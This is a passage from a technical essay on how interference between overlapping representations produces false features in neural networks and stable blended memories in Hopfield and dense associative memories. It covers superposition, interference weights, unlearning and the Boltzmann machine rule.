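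Neither a different threshold nor a more elaborate readout would help. The directions at 0 and 144 degrees add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at exactly 72 degrees. The third feature alone produces the same activity at a strength of 0.62, so the code has lost the information about which features were active, as it did for the two dots whose coordinates could no longer be paired. If the two active features are neighbours, each reads 1.31 and nothing else is positive. Half of the ten possible pairs therefore produce a false feature.

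The threshold also removes true features with a strength below 0.31, even when only one feature is active, because they give the same reading as interference from a neighbour.

### How training sets directions and thresholds

Elhage and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent on the loss

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. Suppose the feature is absent but its output is a positive number *r*. This adds $I_i r^2$ to the loss, so gradient descent lowers the bias and turns the feature's direction away from the current activity. Once the reading is below zero, the output is exactly zero and this example has no further effect. Inputs in which the feature is present but reads too low pull the other way. In the trained pentagons, the balance was a slightly negative bias and directions slightly longer than 1, which made up for the signal lost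 to the threshold.

For the pair at 0 and 144 degrees, both true readings are below the threshold. ReLU passes no gradient there, so training on this example lowers the false reading but does not directly recover the missing features.

Such pairs also matter little when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues obtained the regular pentagon with each feature active 5% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the threshold works on those inputs. If each feature were active half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature would contain two or more. When features were active often, the trained model kept only the most important ones, at right angles to each other.

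Without ReLU, the model is purely linear and superposition is never worthwhile, because the interference from representing an extra feature provably matches or outweighs the benefit. With ReLU, a feature can go unlearned, share space with other features, or have a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues found that the outcome changed abruptly as they varied sparsity and importance.

Training also favours arrangements in which the overlaps are negative, because ReLU removes negative interference when one feature is active, so the interference adds no loss. The most common arrangement was a pair of features with opposite directions. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and the network outputs neither, which omits two real features but doesn't create a false one. Triangles and tetrahedra of features also appeared. They too have only negative overlaps, so an absent feature's value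 is never positive before the bias is added.

This solution works for at most 2*m* features in *m* dimensions, because no larger set of directions can avoid positive overlap. A network that represents more than two features per dimension must have some pairs that overlap positively and so falsely support each other. The pentagon is an example, with five features in two dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trend in these models, with little interference at low compression and a lot at high compression. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

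### Harmful weights that survive training

When two layers both hold features in superposition, the effective connections between those features also overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such a connection an interference weight if it has no effect on the loss or raises it. They examined a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Its matrix *W* has 2,000 entries, but these determine 10,000 connections between features. Gradient descent can't set each connection separately, because changing one entry of *W* changes many connections.

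Olah and colleagues trained the model twice from different random starts. The connections that the task required were strongly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. In a harder version of the task, useful and harmful weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights could not separate them. They describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to give them low confidence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduces the basic model and finds that filtering out the interference weights lowers the trained model's loss, so those weights do harm in this case.

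Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code. Writing out every connection between the model's words, positions, internal features and outputs gives about 331 million weights.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. After the piece "IN", it should predict "E". Three paths through the network add to the score of each possible continuation, and none of them gives "E" the highest score. The direct path from the current piece gives the highest score to " Mrs". The path through attention, which brings in information from earlier pieces, gives it to "ely". The remaining path gives it to "ATION", which would make ACETYLCHOLINATION, a plausible blend that looks like a technical term but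 isn't one. "E" still gets the highest total, because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, so the other two paths outweigh the one that supports the blend.

Turner and colleagues found that the largest direct weight from "IN" supports the continuation "utions". This sequence never occurs in the training text, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight survives because other paths nearly always give "utions" a very low score, so it seldom affects the output much. Its influence on the final probabilities is about a thousand times weaker than that of the most influential weights from "IN".

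The whole model followed this pattern. Among 1,111 sampled weights, those with the most influence on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most influential helpful weight in each group had at least ten times the influence of any harmful one. Harmful weights were common at moderate influence. Removing the least influential 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to their effect on the loss, so it corrects the damaging ones and changes the others little.

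Results from this model may not generalise far. It is tiny, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and Turner and colleagues used no weight decay, so longer or more regularised training might remove some of the harmful weights. Their measure of harm is also an average over the training text. A weight whose effect other paths cancel in familiar contexts could matter more where those paths are inactive.

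### Penalties on overlap

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks weights during training. The benefit of representing a feature in superposition may only just exceed the harm from the interference it causes, so a modest penalty on its weights can remove it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports experiments on small models in which a weight decay of about 0.5 came closest to eliminating superposition, with the first *m* features represented perfectly in *m* dimensions. Weaker decay could leave superposition in place, and stronger decay suppressed features that the model had room for. Because weight decay reduces interference by removing features, a network trained to produce fewer false features may also miss more true ones.

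Another approach is to spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which reduced interference and improved performance in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025).

A penalty can also act on the overlaps themselves. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 65,536 directions and used 20 at a time. They trained it to reproduce the activity, with an added penalty

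$$\lambda\sum_{j<k}(\mathbf f_j\cdot\mathbf f_k)^2$$

where $\mathbf f_j$ is the direction of feature *j*. To save computation, they applied the penalty at each step to 1,024 directions chosen at random. They then fixed the dictionary in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 26 layers, and trained the rest of the model to work around it.

The penalty made the directions nearly orthogonal. Their overlap was greatest without it and fell steadily as λ rose, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed about the same. The penalty also made it easier to change one feature without disturbing others. In a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624.

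They proved, for a simplified linear model, an upper limit on the error that interference causes in the output. The limit is proportional to the average squared overlap, and it rises with the number of active features. The overlap can't reach zero, however. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{j,k}(\mathbf f_j\cdot\mathbf f_k)^2\ge\frac1m$$

where the sum includes each direction's overlap with itself.

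The pentagon already meets this minimum of one half, so a penalty on squared overlap would not change it or remove its false feature. The penalty treats positive and negative overlaps alike, although only positive ones can create false features. Miller and colleagues' accuracy test cannot be used to determine how much this matters in practice, because it counts all wrong answers without identifying those caused by false features.

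### A test for error correction in language models

If large language models compute with features in superposition, theory predicts that they need some way to suppress interference while keeping real signals. Thresholds do this in the small models. A mechanism like this in a large model would have to treat the directions of real features differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this difference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by disturbing the activity inside six models from different families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

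The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. At an early layer, they rotated its activity by a small angle towards a chosen direction and measured how much it changed near the end of the network. Very small rotations had almost no effect. Beyond a certain angle, the effect grew quickly, and they recorded the angle at which it crossed a set threshold.

The candidate features that they tested in all six models came from matched pairs of prompts. For gender, for example, they took the average difference in activity between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The crucial comparison was between a push along one such direction and a push along a mixture of two. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the sizes of push that reach the threshold along each direction alone, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the amounts of each in a mixture that just reaches it. They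 fitted the curve

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{t_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{s_2}{t_2}\right)^p=1$$

If the exponent *p* is 2, the mixture has no disadvantage. If *p* is greater than 2, the network resists mixtures more than it resists single features. An exponent of 2 could not protect all the features of a model in superposition, because it allows no more specially sensitive directions than dimensions.

The median exponent was about 2.3 for the directions from matched prompts. Two other methods of finding candidate features gave medians of about 2.2. The exponent was about 2 for random directions, for the directions along which activity varied most, and for differences between unrelated prompts. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the candidate features towards random directions, the exponent fell smoothly from 2.4 to 2. The result held in all six models and with several other ways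 of measuring the effect.

The effect is small in absolute terms. With an exponent of *p* = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction. The true exponent may be higher, since the candidate features are approximations. In a small denoising network whose real features were known, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned.

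Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the resistance to small pushes might have another cause, such as a tendency to return unusual activity to the model's normal range. A high exponent also does not prove that a direction is a feature. When they searched for directions with the highest exponents, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The experiment also did not test whether suppressing mixtures of features prevents false outputs, since it measured responses to artificial disturbances and did not compare true answers with invented ones. A mechanism that suppresses mixtures but lets single features through would not stop interference that points along a real feature's direction, as the sum of two features does in the pentagon. Connecting particular features to a model's false answers requires different experiments.

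### Dense, correlated and unfamiliar inputs

Thresholds work when the interference is smaller than the signal, which becomes less likely as more features are active. Suppose a network has 60,000 feature directions in 2,000 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible. The minimum above implies a typical overlap of about 0.02, positive or negative. If 20 features are active at full strength and their contributions to an absent feature's reading have random signs, the typical total is about 0.1, which a modest threshold removes. With 500 active features, the typical total is about 0.5, and a threshold high enough to remove it would also remove many true features.

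Correlated features are a problem because their contributions may not cancel. Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to place features that occur together at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, it places them side by side, where each raises the reading of the other. This does little harm as long as the features occur together. With even less room, the network merges them into one direction that represents their average. Suppose fur and ears share such a direction because the training images nearly always show both. An animal with fur but no visible ears then produces a reading of 0.5 for each. The reading for ears is false, but such animals are rare in the training data, so separating the two features would reduce the loss very little.

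Inputs unlike the training data can combine features in ways that training never penalised. Olah and colleagues built a model with two sets of 100 features, in which each input could activate features from only one set. The connections between the sets varied more widely than those within them, and some were strongly negative. Interference between the sets added nothing to the loss, so training had not reduced it. An input that activated both sets would cause stronger interference than any training input.

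An adversary can search for inputs that produce false features. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes to the input of up to a tenth of its average size and chose the ones that did the most damage. The model became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. More training data of the same kind would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Training on the attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it completely required attacks 80% as large as the input.

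## Stable blends in associative memories

Interference between overlapping codes can add a false feature to a network's output, but the error lasts only as long as the input that causes it. When a network's units feed back on one another, interference can also create stable blends, which persist after the input is gone. The standard example is the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of associative memory that is simple enough for mathematicians to prove which blends are stable and under what conditions.

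### How the network settles

A Hopfield network has *N* units, each with an activity $S_i$ of either +1 or −1. It stores *M* patterns, and $x_i^\mu$ is the value of unit *i* in pattern $\mu$. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the weight between two different units as

$$w_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{M}x_i^\mu x_j^\mu$$

This is Hebb's rule. Apart from the factor $1/N$, it is the same rule of adding or subtracting 1 used earlier to explain why a network can't distinguish a confabulation from a memory. In this version, no unit connects to itself.

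To recall a pattern, the network starts from a cue, such as a damaged copy of the pattern, and updates one unit at a time. The chosen unit receives a total input called the field,

$$h_i=\sum_j w_{ij}S_j$$

and becomes +1 if the field is positive and −1 if it is negative. The energy of the whole state is

$$E=-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}S_iS_j$$

An update never raises this energy. A unit flips only if its activity and its field have opposite signs. Because the weights are the same in both directions, the flip changes the energy by $2S_ih_i$, where $S_i$ is the activity before the flip. This product is negative, so the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so it eventually reaches one in which every unit's activity has the same sign as its field.

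The overlap between the current state and pattern $\mu$ is

$$m_\mu=\frac1N\sum_i x_i^\mu S_i$$

It is 1 if the two are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every unit has the opposite sign. When *M* is much smaller than *N*, the field is very nearly

$$h_i=\sum_\mu m_\mu x_i^\mu$$

So each stored pattern pushes the unit towards its own value, with a strength equal to its overlap with the current state.

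Suppose the patterns are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely at every unit. If the network is in pattern 1, that pattern contributes $x_i^1$ to the field at unit $i$, and that term has the right sign and size 1. The other patterns contribute a random amount called cross-talk, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{M/N}$. A unit flips wrongly only if the cross-talk has the opposite sign to $x_i^1$ and is larger than 1. Mehlig calculates that this has about a 1% chance of happening at the first update when there are 0.185 patterns per unit.

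Reversing the sign of every unit leaves the energy unchanged, so the inverse of each stable pattern is also stable. An inverse is a spurious state, since it is not one of the stored patterns, but it is not a blend.

### The majority vote of three memories

The simplest stable blend comes from three random patterns. Let each unit take the value that at least two of the patterns give it:

$$S_i=\operatorname{sgn}(x_i^1+x_i^2+x_i^3)$$

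The three patterns can have eight equally likely combinations of values at a unit. The table gives the four with a majority of +1. The other four are the same with every sign reversed.

| Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Majority | Field without cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3/2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1/2 |

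Each pattern agrees with the majority in three rows out of four. It therefore has the same value as the blend at three quarters of the units and the opposite value at one quarter, which gives an overlap of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. With three overlaps of one half, the field on each unit is

$$h_i=\tfrac12(x_i^1+x_i^2+x_i^3)+\text{cross-talk}$$

The sum in brackets has the sign of the majority, which is the sign the unit already has. As long as the cross-talk stays below 1/2, no unit flips and the blend is stable.

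This blend is a confabulation in the sense of Hinton and colleagues, because its stability comes entirely from weight changes that stored other patterns. It is less stable than a real memory. The smallest field holding it in place is 1/2, compared with 1 for a stored pattern, and its energy per unit is −0.375, compared with −0.5. An observer who knew the energy of a typical memory could use this difference to detect the blend, but the update rule cannot, because it depends only on the sign of each field.

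In a large network with little cross-talk, a cue leads to the blend whenever its largest overlap with the three patterns is smaller than the sum of the other two. Suppose the overlaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. At a unit where pattern 1 disagrees with the other two, they contribute 0.5 and pattern 1 contributes 0.4, so the unit takes the majority value. The same is true where pattern 2 or pattern 3 disagrees, so if all units update at once, the network reaches the blend in a single step. If the first overlap is 0.6 instead, it exceeds the sum of the other two, so every unit takes its value from pattern 1 and the network recalls that pattern correctly.

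### Ties, unequal mixtures and their number

Two patterns cannot form a stable blend in this way. Two random patterns disagree at half of the units, so the vote ties there. If the state overlaps equally with both patterns, their contributions to the field cancel at those units. If it overlaps slightly more with pattern 1, the field at every tied unit takes the sign of pattern 1. As units flip to match, the overlap with pattern 1 grows until the network has recalled it completely. Every even number of patterns leaves some ties. With four patterns, the vote ties at three eighths of the units.

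Patterns can contribute unequally to a blend. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks*, constructs a large family of mixtures in which some patterns break the ties left by others. In the simplest unequal case, the network's state matches patterns 1 and 2 wherever they agree, and elsewhere matches the majority of patterns 3, 4 and 5. Its overlap is 1/2 with each of the first two patterns and 1/4 with each of the other three. Where the first two agree, their contribution of 1 to the field outweighs the other three, which contribute at most 3/4 in the opposite direction. Where the first two disagree, their contributions cancel, and the other three determine the sign of the field.

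The number of blends grows much faster than the number of memories. Any three patterns can form one, and each pattern can also enter in its inverted form, so there are

$$2^3\binom{M}{3}$$

three-pattern mixtures. Ten stored patterns give 960 of them and a hundred patterns give about 1.3 million. Gayrard proves that the number of mixtures of *n* patterns grows in proportion to $M^n$ for every odd *n*.

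For random patterns, Gayrard proves that a given three-pattern mixture is exactly stable, at every unit, if the network is large enough and *M* is below roughly $N/(16\ln N)$. The same theorem guarantees that a given stored pattern is stable up to about $N/(4\ln N)$. At a somewhat lower load, all the three-pattern mixtures are stable at once. Gayrard conjectures that the family contains every stable state that overlaps with a limited number of patterns. It contains all those found in earlier numerical work, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

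### Above 0.14 patterns per unit

Adding more patterns destabilises the mixtures before the stored patterns, because smaller fields hold the mixtures in place. At 0.05 patterns per unit, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is about 0.22. At the first update, this cross-talk would flip only about four units in a million in a stored pattern, but almost 1% of the units in a three-pattern mixture. Recognisable blends are therefore mainly a problem in lightly loaded networks, and keeping the number of memories well below the maximum is not enough to avoid them.

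The stored patterns themselves fail at a higher load. Gayrard recounts that Hopfield found a limit of about 0.15 patterns per unit in simulations, and that a later calculation using methods from physics gave 0.138. At 0.138, cross-talk flips only about 0.4% of a stored pattern's units at the first update, but each wrong unit adds error to the fields of the others, so errors can multiply. Above the limit, the network loses its memories altogether.

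A network that stores many patterns also has stable states that do not resemble any small group of memories. Physicists call them spin-glass states, after disordered magnets that follow the same mathematics. An overloaded network therefore still settles into a stable state, but its output no longer consists of recognisable parts of a few memories.

### Do blends depend on binary units?

Real neurons have more than two levels of activity. In *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* (2003), Roudi and Treves argued that mixtures were largely an artefact of models whose neurons have only two. They used threshold-linear units, which respond like the ReLU units in the models of superposition but with an adjustable slope.

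Their example is a memory that contains a horse and a donkey and receives a cue that looks like a mule. The network should recall one of the two animals if it has no stable mixture of them, but it may get stuck on the mule if it does.

Roudi and Treves looked for mixtures, states that overlap equally with two or three patterns, and tested whether small disturbances to them would grow. A stable mixture has to withstand a change in its overall strength, a shift in the balance between its patterns, and the intrusion of other patterns. When only a small share of units was active in each pattern, no mixture was stable. In simulations, one pattern grew and the rest faded.

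When the patterns were binary and many units were active, some mixtures were stable, including mixtures of two patterns, which are unstable in the original Hopfield network. Roudi and Treves then gave the patterns themselves graded values, using either three levels of activity or an exponential distribution, and found no stable mixtures. In one simulation with 10,000 units and four stored patterns, the network started with equal overlap with three of them. With binary patterns, it stayed in a mixture of all three for most slopes of the units' response, but with three-level patterns it always settled on one. Removing most of the connections did not change these conclusions. Roudi and Treves called stable mixtures "almost a pathological feature" of binary coding and doubted models of schizophrenia that depend on them.

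This result is good evidence against treating the majority vote of three patterns as a general model of memory errors. However, it covers only mixtures of two or three patterns at equal strength, and the calculation relies on a method from physics that is not fully rigorous. Graded units also do not always remove blends. Gayrard notes that when graded units respond steeply enough to their input, a Hopfield network has the same stable states as its binary version. Whether blends are stable therefore depends on both the shape of the response and the values in the patterns.

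### Steeper energies store more memories and more blends

A dense associative memory is a Hopfield network with a steeper energy. Up to a constant factor, the general form is

$$E=-\sum_\mu F(m_\mu)$$

and the original network has $F(m)=m^2/2$. A dense memory uses $F(m)=m^k/k$ with a larger exponent *k*. Each pattern now influences the field with strength $m_\mu^{k-1}$ instead of $m_\mu$:

$$h_i=\sum_\mu m_\mu^{k-1}x_i^\mu$$

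Higher powers shrink the contribution of small overlaps. In a network of 10,000 units, the overlap with an unrelated pattern is typically about 0.01. It contributes 0.01 to the field when *k* = 2 and one millionth when *k* = 4, while a perfect match contributes 1 in both cases. The total cross-talk from *M* patterns is therefore of order $\sqrt{M}\,N^{-(k-1)/2}$ and stays small until *M* approaches $N^{k-1}$. With *k* = 4, capacity grows roughly as the cube of the number of units, although the exact limit also includes a constant and, for error-free recall, a logarithmic factor.

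A steeper energy does not eliminate the majority-vote blend, although it favours close matches. The blend overlaps equally with all three patterns, so raising the overlaps to a higher power reduces all three contributions by the same factor, and the field keeps the sign of the majority.

Gayrard proves a general version of this. The possible sets of overlaps come from one common class for all models of Hopfield type, and the choice of *F* only determines which members a particular model allows. The condition is that wherever the leading patterns do not cancel, they must outweigh all the others combined. Gayrard also proves that when *F* is a power with any fixed exponent, mixtures remain stable up to loads that grow with *N* at the same rate as the capacity for real memories.

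A steeper energy can even stabilize blends that were unstable in the original network. For example, a blend might have overlaps of 1/2 with two leading patterns and 5/32 with seven others, which decide the units on which the leaders disagree. In the original network, the leaders contribute 1 where they agree, but the other seven can oppose them with 35/32, so some units flip and the blend is not stable. With *k* = 4, the leaders contribute 0.25 and the others can oppose them with at most 0.027, so the blend is stable.

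Barra, Beccaria and Fachechi (2018) tested a different change to the energy in *A relativistic extension of Hopfield neural networks via the mechanical analogy*, using terms that alternate in sign. In their simulations with few patterns, spurious states became less stable.

Gayrard also states a stability theorem for an exponential energy, $F(m)=e^{\beta Nm}$, where $\beta$ sets the steepness. This result looks doubtful for random patterns, because in a finite network the three overlaps of a majority vote are only approximately 1/2 and differ from one another by about $1/\sqrt N$. The exponential then makes the patterns' contributions differ by a factor of about $e^{\beta\sqrt N}$. In a large network, the pattern with the highest overlap should therefore determine every unit, and the state should change from the majority vote to that memory. Blends under exponential energies are easier to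 understand when the states are continuous and the stored patterns lie close together.

### When two memories merge

Let a memory now be a point $\xi_\mu$ in space, and let the state *x* be any point, not just a list of +1s and −1s. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, examine the widely used softmax energy, also called log-sum-exp:

$$E(x)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_\mu\exp\!\left(-\frac\beta2\lVert x-\xi_\mu\rVert^2\right)$$

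Each memory contributes a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the bumps narrower. Recall starts at the cue and moves downhill in energy. At an energy minimum, the state is a weighted average of the memories, with the highest weights on the nearest ones. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same kind of weighted average in their attention step.

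Place two memories a distance *D* apart, at −*D*/2 and +*D*/2. The relative weights at a point *x* on the line between them depend on $e^{\beta Dx}$, and setting the state equal to its weighted average gives

$$x=\frac D2\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta Dx}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint *x* = 0 always solves this equation. The right-hand side has slope $\beta D^2/4$ at that point and flattens out on either side. If the slope is at most 1, the midpoint is the only solution, and it is the only minimum of the energy. Two memories therefore merge when

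$$D\le\frac{2}{\sqrt\beta}$$

which means that they lie within two standard deviations of each other. Every cue then leads to the midpoint, and the network can no longer recall either memory. If they are further apart, the midpoint becomes unstable and there is one minimum near each memory, pulled slightly towards the other.

So with two memories, this energy produces either a blend or two slightly distorted memories, but never both. More generally, Hoover and colleagues argue that new minima appear under the softmax energy only when memories merge, and that the merged memories are then lost.

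### A third minimum beside two intact memories

Hoover and colleagues propose a different energy, which they call log-sum-ReLU. It replaces each bell-shaped bump with one that falls to exactly zero at a finite distance:

$$E(x)=-\frac1\beta\log\left(\epsilon+\sum_\mu\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1-\frac\beta2\lVert x-\xi_\mu\rVert^2\right)\right)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only keeps the energy finite far from every memory, so the example below leaves it out.

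With memories at 0 and 1 on a line and $\beta=3$, each memory contributes $1-1.5d^2$ at a distance *d*, and nothing beyond *d* ≈ 0.82. At *x* = 0, the first memory contributes 1 and the second is out of range, so the sum is 1 and the energy is 0. A small step in either direction reduces the first contribution while the second remains zero, so the energy rises. The memory at 0 is therefore an exact minimum, and so is the memory at 1 by the same argument.

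Between about 0.18 and 0.82, both memories contribute, and their sum is

$$1.25-3(x-0.5)^2$$

This is greatest at *x* = 0.5, where each memory contributes 0.625. The energy there is −(ln 1.25)/3 ≈ −0.074, lower than at either memory. This point is a new stable state, and both memories remain stable at their original positions.

The blend at 0.5 is also easy to reach. The energy at the barriers near 0.18 and 0.82 is only about 0.017. Recall from any cue between these barriers, a range covering almost two thirds of the interval between the memories, ends at the blend. For example, a cue of 0.3 is closer to the memory at 0 than to the one at 1, but recall from it ends at 0.5.

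The table shows how the two energies behave for the same pair of memories as $\beta$ increases.

| $\beta$ | Minima of the softmax energy | Minima of the log-sum-ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, 1 and a deeper one at 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.07 and 0.93 | 0, 1 and a shallower one at 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.007 and 0.993 | 0 and 1 |

For these two memories, the extra minimum exists when $\beta$ is between 2 and 8, and it is deeper than the memories when $\beta$ is below 4. Whether such a minimum appears depends on the exact shape of the bump. Hoover and colleagues found no extra minimum with one smoother bump that also falls to zero at a finite distance.

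With more memories, a minimum can form at the average of any group of them if that average is within range of every member and out of range of all other memories. Hoover and colleagues call these minima emergent memories. In experiments with random points, emergent memories could outnumber the stored points by several orders of magnitude while most stored points remained recoverable.

They distinguish these minima from classical spurious states, which they say appear when a network is loaded beyond its capacity. Memories are lost above 0.138 patterns per unit, but mixtures can appear well below that load. In the original Hopfield network at low load, the majority vote of three patterns is stable while the three patterns themselves remain intact memories. The coexistence of exact memories and blends is therefore new compared with the softmax energy, but not for associative memories in general.

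### The analogy with hallucination

Hoover and colleagues compare emergent memories to cases in which a language model hallucinates but can give the correct fact in another setting. In an associative memory, two stored facts might interfere and create a minimum between them that looks meaningful but corresponds to neither fact. Because the original minima survive, a different cue can still recover the correct facts. Two memories that merge under the softmax energy would be a poorer analogy, since the original memories are gone.

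The comparison is most useful for showing that a system can store every item perfectly and still produce false ones. Checking that a network recalls all its training items would not reveal the extra minima. Finding them would require searching the space between the items or testing cues that resemble several items at once.

It is much weaker as an account of language models, because Hoover and colleagues did not test one. Their definition requires an explicit energy function and a known list of stored facts, and a language model has neither. Their network also fails differently. When a cue is far from everything the network has stored, the energy is flat and the state does not move, whereas a language model can usually produce a fluent answer to a question about something it has never encountered.

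The blends also differ in structure from a false biography. An emergent memory is always an average. If one person was born in Paris and another in Rome, averaging their codes gives a point halfway between the cities, not a definite birthplace. A majority vote of three memories is closer to a biography made of plausible parts. Each unit takes a value that at least two of the memories share, so the result can combine one detail from the first and second memories with another from the second and third.

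Averages can look meaningful if another network turns them into definite outputs. Hoover and colleagues stored 40 small photographs as lists of 256 numbers produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. All 40 remained recoverable, and the autoencoder turned many of the new minima into plausible pictures, although a good number were blurry. Hoover and colleagues attribute much of the apparent creativity to the autoencoder's code, in which the average of two images can correspond to a reasonable image. They consider such outputs useful for generating new pictures, so a blend's stability does not by itself determine whether it is an error.

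## Unlearning, gradient descent and regularisation in associative memories

Hebb's rule only adds the correlations of the stored patterns. This also stabilises blends of those patterns, and nothing in the rule counteracts them. In 1983, John Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a correction called unlearning, in which the network finds its own stable states and weakens them. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* recounts that their proposal appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as Crick and Mitchison's hypothesis that dreaming sleep erases useless memories. Physicists still call many variants of unlearning "dreaming".

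### Subtracting what the network settles into

Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, set out the procedure step by step. The network first stores its patterns by Hebb's rule. It then starts from a random state and updates its units until it reaches a stable state $S^*$. Every weight between two different units changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=-\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,S_i^*S_j^*$$

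where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. This is Hebb's rule with a minus sign. The network then starts again from a new random state.

One such step raises the energy of any state that has overlap *q* with $S^*$ by about $\varepsilon Nq^2/2$. Suppose the network has settled into the majority vote of three stored patterns, which has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them. The energy of this blend rises by $\varepsilon N/2$, and the energy of each of the three memories rises by $\varepsilon N/8$, a quarter as much.

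The blend also starts out less stable than the memories, since its weakest field is 1/2 and a memory's is 1. Each step that ends in this blend reduces all the fields holding it by $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ it becomes unstable after about 50 such steps. By then, the fields holding each of the three memories have fallen to 0.75 at the units where that memory agrees with the blend and have risen at the others.

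The procedure weakens whichever states the network reaches from random starts. A random state overlaps only slightly with each stored pattern, and often no single overlap is large enough for the network to settle into that pattern. With three patterns in a large network, about 35% of random starts end in a majority vote of the patterns, and the rest end in a memory or its inverse. With many patterns, spurious states vastly outnumber memories. *Dreaming neural networks* (Fachechi, Agliari and Barra, 2018) gives this as the reason a random start is more likely to end in a spurious state.

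### Why too many steps erase the memories

Unlearning is less safe than the calculation for a single blend suggests. With ten stored patterns, each memory is part of 30% of the three-pattern blends, and it is weakened slightly each time the network settles into one of them and unlearns it. If the unlearning steps are spread evenly over all the blends and cross-talk is negligible, the blends become unstable only after about 97% of the unlearning that would cancel the memories. The procedure must therefore have some other benefit to be useful.

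Benedetti and colleagues found one by following the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that the weights only rescale, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which measures how strongly the network supports that pattern. Even random patterns overlap slightly by chance, so Hebb's rule gives strong support to directions that many patterns happen to share and weak support to directions that separate one pattern from the rest. At 0.4 patterns per unit, the support ranges from about 0.14 to 2.7.

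From a random start, activity grows fastest along the strongly supported directions, so the network settles into a state that lies mostly along them. Subtracting that state's correlations from the weights therefore weakens those directions first. Continued unlearning makes the support roughly equal for every direction that the stored patterns span. The field on a stored pattern is then proportional to the pattern itself, with no cross-talk.

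Steps after that only lower the common level. Benedetti and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified version of the procedure with fewer than 0.5 patterns per unit, the weights reach zero after $M/\varepsilon$ steps, where *M* is the number of patterns. For 160 patterns and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 16,000 steps.

In simulations of the original unlearning procedure, the least stable unit across all memories became stable after a certain number of steps, grew more stable for a while, and then became unstable again. The network recovered damaged patterns best just as the last memory became stable. The procedure must therefore be stopped at the right time, but it has no built-in criterion for when to stop.

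*Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* raises a different objection about the purpose of unlearning. It argues that the troublesome states in a brain are memories imprinted too strongly, not meaningless mixtures. Unlearning acts on both, because it weakens whichever states the network reaches most often.

### The Boltzmann machine's second term

David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning rule in 1985 that contains unlearning as one of its two terms. Their network, the Boltzmann machine, has the same energy as a Hopfield network but updates its units at random. A unit becomes +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2h_i/T})$, where $h_i$ is its field and *T* is a temperature that sets the amount of noise. After enough updates, the network visits each state *S* with probability

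$$P(S)=\frac{e^{-E(S)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{S'}e^{-E(S')/T}$$

Training should make the observed data probable. The average log probability of the data is

$$L=-\frac{\langle E\rangle_{\text{data}}}{T}-\log Z$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ enters the energy through the term $-w_{ij}S_iS_j$, so the first part of *L* has the derivative $\langle S_iS_j\rangle_{\text{data}}/T$. For the second part,

$$\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac1Z\sum_S e^{-E(S)/T}\,\frac{S_iS_j}{T}=\frac{\langle S_iS_j\rangle_{\text{model}}}{T}$$

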